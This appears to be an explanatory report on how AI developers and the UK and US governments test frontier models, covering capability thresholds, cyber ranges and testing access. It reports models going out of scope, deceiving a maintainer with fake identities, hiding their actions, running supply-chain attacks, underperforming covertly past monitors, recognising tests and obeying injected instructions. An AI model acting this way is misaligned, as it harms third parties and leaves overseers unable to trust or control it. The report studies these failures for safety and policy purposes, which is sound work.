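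Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude instantly finished tasks that had taken 26% of the working time and gave no help with the rest, the research would take 74% as long and go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed this way, those tasks would have to account for half the working time. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower, because it doesn't finish its own tasks instantly. The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's conclusion that research speed had not doubled, but it doesn't establish it.

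A more serious weakness, which Anthropic points out, is that its own models made the ratings. If Claude overstates its role, the 26% is too high. Changing the rater could also distort the trend if newer models rate the same work differently from older ones. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only a rating error, but the exact figure is less certain.

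OpenAI tests for the same danger by setting tasks rather than measuring shares of work. Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI still placed the model below its High threshold for self-improvement.

### The 2026 change to Anthropic's policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied its thresholds to a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

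The case for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors. It would also lose access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research. The evidence about thresholds had also become harder to interpret. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes how Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where it could no longer easily rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. A strict duty to pause would then depend on survey answers and impressions.

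Critics can reply that safeguards are most likely to be unfinished when competition is fierce, so the exception covers the case the rule was meant for. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. If every developer reasons this way, none will pause, even if all would prefer to.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer partly supports both sides. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept one large run on hold until 28 August, which shows that a developer can stop while competitors continue. But the pause was short and partial, and it followed a public incident rather than a test result. The objection seems stronger the more the public relies on thresholds as a guarantee. Without a firm duty to pause, outsiders mainly learn from a threshold what the company believes about its model, so they need good reason to trust the tests.

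### Weak elicitation

Tests can miss abilities that evaluators fail to draw out of a model. OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might reveal greater capabilities.

The effect can be large. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using an experimental set-up, achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task, well above the 100-fold threshold. The length of a trial can also affect the result. An evaluator who stopped the browser trial with Astra after a day would have recorded a failure.

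In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model should be judged by how much a skilled user can get out of it. That is the right standard for a model on general release, since some of its users will have more time and ingenuity than the company's testers. It also matters for Anthropic's comparisons between models, because two models that score the same under a standard set-up may perform differently under a better one.

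Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version that has not learned to refuse. OpenAI tested one for the Critical level in biology. It scored slightly higher than Astra on two of the new tests and slightly lower on another, but fell short of the pass mark on all three. This suggests that refusals were not what limited Astra's scores.

Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI is retiring one biology test partly because a variable name in the test environment revealed how many of the options were correct, and some versions of the model detected this. Exaggerated scores lead to unnecessary safeguards, whereas weak elicitation can lead a company to omit safeguards it needs. Weak elicitation casts more doubt on the findings that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 and that Astra was below High in self-improvement than on Astra's Critical rating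 in cybersecurity, where the model produced the attacks.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or do worse on purpose. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was already slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when asked to tell tests for research sabotage from ordinary work, with a gap of two or three percentage points in some settings.

Test awareness became harder to measure in the following year's models. Evaluators usually look for it in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 voiced this awareness less than Opus 4.5 did in tests, though further analysis suggested that it could still often tell tests from real use. Mowshowitz predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and say so less.

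Claude Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of being tested more than other recent Anthropic models did. *Claude Opus 4.8*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic responded by testing the model internally and by using test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real ones. The results looked good, though the essay questions whether this solves the problem. These tests are at least a useful check, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test should do worse in them.

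Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness that it was being tested in 41% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51% of samples. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often voiced awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

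OpenAI partly addressed this by taking more than 54,000 real tasks that its staff had given to its programming agent and simulating how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would continue them. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower count, though silent awareness could still affect the result.

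Deliberate underperformance is more worrying for capability thresholds. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests and hide it, the model's scores fell and the company's monitors mostly failed to detect the deception. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can underperform covertly, but not whether it would choose to. Still, the result weakens any argument that a model is below a threshold because it failed the tests and the monitors flagged nothing.

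### Who checks the company

Both companies use outside testers. Anthropic names AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR tested Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had Irregular test Astra on cybersecurity, Apollo on deception and SecureBio, a nonprofit, on biology. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version and the ordinary pre-release version, which scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, close to OpenAI's own figure.

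Outside testers are most useful when they try something the company did not. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI designed a test in which a model faced an extremely hard hacking task and could cheat by attacking nearby systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had warned that this result provides limited evidence about other tasks. In AISI's simulations, which the next section covers, Astra did attack targets outside its permitted scope.

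The testers' position remains weak. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. OpenAI also publishes the summary that most readers will see, and can revise it. Six days after releasing Astra, the company made a welcome correction to the system card, stressing that a lack of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

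In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company instead of testing a finished model for a few days. He committed Anthropic to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could observe how a company decides on a model's classification and see results that it leaves out of the system card. They could also test versions of a model from different stages of training, which would make a sudden drop in performance easier to spot.

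METR's work inside Anthropic from August to October is the clearest public example so far, although it began before the pledge. It produced an estimate of research speed that didn't depend on Claude's ratings of its own work. But Anthropic cut much of the evidence from the published version, which shows that an embedded evaluator can learn a great deal and still be unable to show the public why its conclusions are right. The pledges would be more useful if evaluators could publish without the company's approval and if the company could not end their access after an unwelcome finding. They are also voluntary, so they lack the force of the audit laws that some American states have passed.

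## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' consent, but it is part of the British government, and its results inform official advice on cyber defence. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name and a narrower remit in 2025, according to its review of that year. Its staff test whether models could help someone misuse biology or chemistry or carry out hacking, what models can do on their own, and how well developers' safeguards hold up.

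The institute took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 members by May 2024, according to progress reports listed on its blog. With partners, it also backs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that had £27 million by February 2026 and was paying for 60 projects.

Developers give AISI models before release under voluntary agreements, The Indian Express reports. AISI published its first pre-release tests in late 2024, covering an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both jointly with its American counterpart. As a trusted partner, AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, which ordinary customers can't do. This lets it see what a model can do without them.

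### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. In each, a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On apprentice-level tasks, the success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

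Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

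Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI tested a version of the model saved later in its development, and it finished both ranges.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
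| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

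Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to measure small differences. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of the nine successes in their 20 combined attempts about 18% of the time by chance. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

Nobody defended either of these ranges. The agent started with access to the network and wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but that the tests couldn't show how it would do against strong defences.

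Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, has much stronger defences. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had planted a route to success in the earlier ranges but not in this one, so the agents had to find weaknesses that its builders didn't know about.

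Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI saw the agents form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no earlier range had prompted. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, and this difference is far too large to be luck.

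AISI had made the task easier in several ways. It turned off the models' safeguards and a built-in Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. The simulated network had automatic security software but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. An error in the network's set-up also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs therefore show what an agent can do after someone has given it some access to the network.

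The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Real companies have old machines and careless users, which Zero Energy lacked, but the better-run ones also have people watching for intruders. The result should alarm companies that have those weaknesses and nobody watching.

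The lack of safeguards in testing is less reassuring than it seems. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the safeguards of every system AISI had tested by late 2025 could be bypassed in some way, although the time needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because the estimate comes from easier tests than Zero Energy.

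### The doubling time for cyber tasks

AISI also measures cyber capability with time horizons, much as METR does for software. It uses the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Progress had sped up, and by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The new estimate implies that the horizon grows by a factor of 5.9 a year, rather than 2.8.

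The newer figure doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. That agreement is useful because the two organisations use different tasks, although they test many of the same models.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Like METR, AISI therefore has too few long tasks to measure the time horizons of such models reliably.

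AISI deliberately holds scores down by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent on a cyber range can use up to 100 million. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but recent models gain more than older ones from a larger budget, so it probably hides some of the growth as well as some of the skill. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare should treat 4.7 months as a conservative estimate of the pace of growth.

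### Skills for self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to do this. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' success rate on self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

AISI saw such skills only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A model that succeeds at separate tasks may still be unable to do the whole job. If replication took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the full sequence would work about 8% of the time. An agent that could retry failed steps would do much better.

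In March 2026 AISI released another test, SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment that separates them from other systems. Escaping is one step a model would need to take before it could copy itself elsewhere. In July, AISI's agents misbehaved on the open internet, so the finding that models showed no spontaneous harmful behaviour no longer held. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

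### The live-internet runs of July 2026

On 21 July, AISI reported that every model in its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat. It defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

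Four days later AISI began comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
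|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one long effort.

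That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, from which it might have spread to other people's software. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

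GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, opened accounts with outside services, and put a server containing attack code on the public internet. The server didn't work, and OpenAI has no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

The agents did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. But OpenAI says that the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were not, so the agents knew what they were supposed to attack. A human security tester with the same list would hardly need a separate rule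 against deceiving people.

AISI stresses that the public can't buy these models in the form it tested. This difference matters most for the cyber classifiers. The internet access was more realistic, because many customers give their agents a browser. AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, but it did occur in these runs without anyone asking for it. The results suggest looking for it next in the models used by developers' own staff and trusted partners, which have looser safeguards than the public versions.

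The incident also showed that AISI had not been monitoring the evaluation itself. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security system flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI then contained the activity within about an hour. It has since started building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and it now requires staff to justify internet access. It kept internet access off for Zero Energy. It also began checking older evaluations for similar behaviour and asked METR to review the incident. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

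### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then built a simulated test based on the July incident. The agent had a security task and could cheat through a supply-chain attack, by planting malicious code in simulated outside software that other people install. The test involved no live systems, and AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

The version of GPT-6 Astra that AISI tested before release completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

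These percentages reflect both skill and inclination, because a weaker model may try an attack and fail. Skill can't fully explain the differences, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models. Astra was the only one of the three that asked for permission, which it often did before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator would want a model to ask, but asking offers little protection when a company lets agents run overnight with nobody there to answer.

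OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and its own test of attacks on off-limits systems supported that. In AISI's simulation, however, Sol did better than Astra. Both results can be correct because each test covers only one situation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI may have improved Astra's behaviour mainly in similar situations. A buyer or regulator who had seen only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

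AISI considers simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation of its result. Astra may have attacked more freely because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation. Such signs are hard to hide. In April 2026 an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes worked out the name of the institute and the identity of one of its operators, despite measures to prevent this. AISI still thinks that Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 did so in July.

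OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour in the public version of Astra, but they don't remove the tendency. The risk is therefore greater where the filters are looser, as they are for the security specialists in OpenAI's access programme. AISI also acknowledges that tests built from past incidents can't reveal a kind of failure that no model has yet shown.

### Permission to test

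AISI could run the Astra test because OpenAI allowed it to. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The launch came a month after the July incident, and AISI could not check beforehand whether the new model behaved better than Mythos 5.

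In June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, after someone found a way round their safeguards. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* cites an August report in the *Financial Times* that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Some British officials suspected that the US government was also behind the decision on Mythos 5.1, but nobody confirmed it.

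AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the matter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In his view, the institute's relationships with developers still let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

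Later in September, the White House reportedly asked that US agencies test new models first. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

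In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. He said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Ministers have never confirmed that it lost access more widely. OpenAI says AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

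Officials who spoke to the *Financial Times* were more pessimistic. They saw a protectionist shift among American technology companies and feared that AISI would stop getting the most advanced models. The European Commission had objected to the June restrictions on similar grounds, warning that security measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

The American argument has some merit. A model that can break into hardened networks is dangerous to share, and a short delay gives the US government time to fix its own systems. The delay does Britain little harm if AISI still gets the model before release, but much more if the model is already in use by then, because the developer can no longer easily change it in response to what AISI finds, and British organisations may face attacks that nobody in their government has studied.

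Events since October suggest that the worst fears were premature, at least for OpenAI and Google. They don't settle the matter for Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions in July. De Zoete's defence also amounts to a partial concession, because AISI can miss a change specific to one company if it tests only some of the models that matter. Narayan himself said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

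## US federal testing and the centre now called CAISSI

AISI's American counterpart does similar work with about an eighth of the money and publishes much less about American models. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and remains part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

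Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks the centre was given when it was renamed in 2025. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical misuse. It also examines foreign models for backdoors (hidden features that would give someone else access) and other covert malicious behaviour.

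### Agreements with developers

The centre can't compel a company to hand over a model, so its access to unreleased American models depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024. These gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but didn't provide for any public account of the tests, as the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the administration's priorities, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

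Open-weight models are simpler to test because the centre can download and run them without asking for access. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, including the one the centre examined in its most detailed recent evaluation.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, assesses how far a leading Chinese model is behind the American frontier. The centre itself ran the model on cloud computers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check for mistakes in its set-up, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public test of scientific knowledge.

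It then used nine benchmarks in five fields, which it had committed to before it saw the results. Two are not public. One is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the other is PortBench, the centre's own test, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language. The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
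|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
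| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All fields | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a standard curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to the model's ability and the task's difficulty. The centre estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is too small to separate them, given margins of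 error of 28 and 46 points.

The centre compared trend lines for American and Chinese models and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of two months.

Three tests account for most of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on the cyber challenges, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but at most seven points behind on the other six tests. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material close to the public tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate good models. Either way, a government learns more from the harder and less familiar tests. But outsiders can't check the private ones, and the 32% on the cyber challenges is an estimate from a subset of them. The result is also sensitive to a few tests, because the fields are weighted equally and cyber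 and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each.

The centre used a simple standard agent and capped each attempt at the cyber challenges and PortBench at a million weighted tokens. Identical conditions make the comparison fairer, but they don't show the most that either model could do. The centre says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons. The eight-month gap is therefore a better guide to who is ahead than to how dangerous a model might be when skilled people use it.

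Every score in the table also counts only solved tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, illustrates this limitation in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* with an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which an evaluator would find only by reading all its steps. Similarly, an agent that solved a hacking challenge by attacking something off limits could get full marks unless somebody read the transcript.

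### Hijacked agents and dual-use chemistry

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported the centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests exposed agents to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

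These results measure whether agents obey an attacker. They are useful to a company choosing a model, but they don't show whether an agent would act outside its permitted bounds with no attacker present, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests.

In chemistry, the centre worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for government and industry, on a benchmark called DualChem. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were right about half the time, with the best at roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from those of experts. When the models identified a possible harmful use, they usually still answered.

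Answering isn't necessarily wrong, since most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have good reasons. The finding that a model's willingness to answer didn't depend on the balance of risk and benefit is more worrying. DualChem alone can't show how much a model would help a novice, which evaluators call uplift, because that requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The centre has since drafted a guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it published on 24 November 2026 and which is open for comment until 22 February.

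There is less public evidence on biology. FrontierScience includes biology questions, but a good score on them shows general scientific skill and is only weak evidence of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

### The count by country

Since the start of 2025 the centre has published at least four evaluations of named models. All four assessed Chinese models, six in total, and included American models only for comparison.

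| Published | Chinese models evaluated | American models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
| After 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Leading American models |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Unnamed leading models |

The date in the second row is when Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking, according to NIST's evaluation. The centre's last published reports devoted to American models appear to be those on the joint tests with AISI in late 2024. They are among the oldest entries in a list of the centre's updates that NIST had online in June 2026.

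The centre's instructions explain much of this. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, while its agreements with American developers don't commit it to publishing anything. Politics may also play a part. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it proved that "American AI dominates". Yet the evaluations include results that don't suit that message. In September 2025 the centre found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

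CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly carried out the most recent evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. On ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models reached the most serious level of attack on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did not reach it on any. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps but finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not block any of this work.

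Readers therefore also learned something about American models' hacking ability. Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the comparison models were unnamed, so readers could not tell which company's model had produced the results. The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

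President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure, but Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a way of testing frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). NIST has only a consultative role, and the order doesn't mention the centre.

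The agencies must maintain a classified set of tests of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early, partly so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

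The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to those trusted partners, so the government may have a model for more than a month before the public does. The period could also be much shorter, since 30 days is the maximum. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and describes the cut as a compromise between the administration's security officials and its opponents of regulation.

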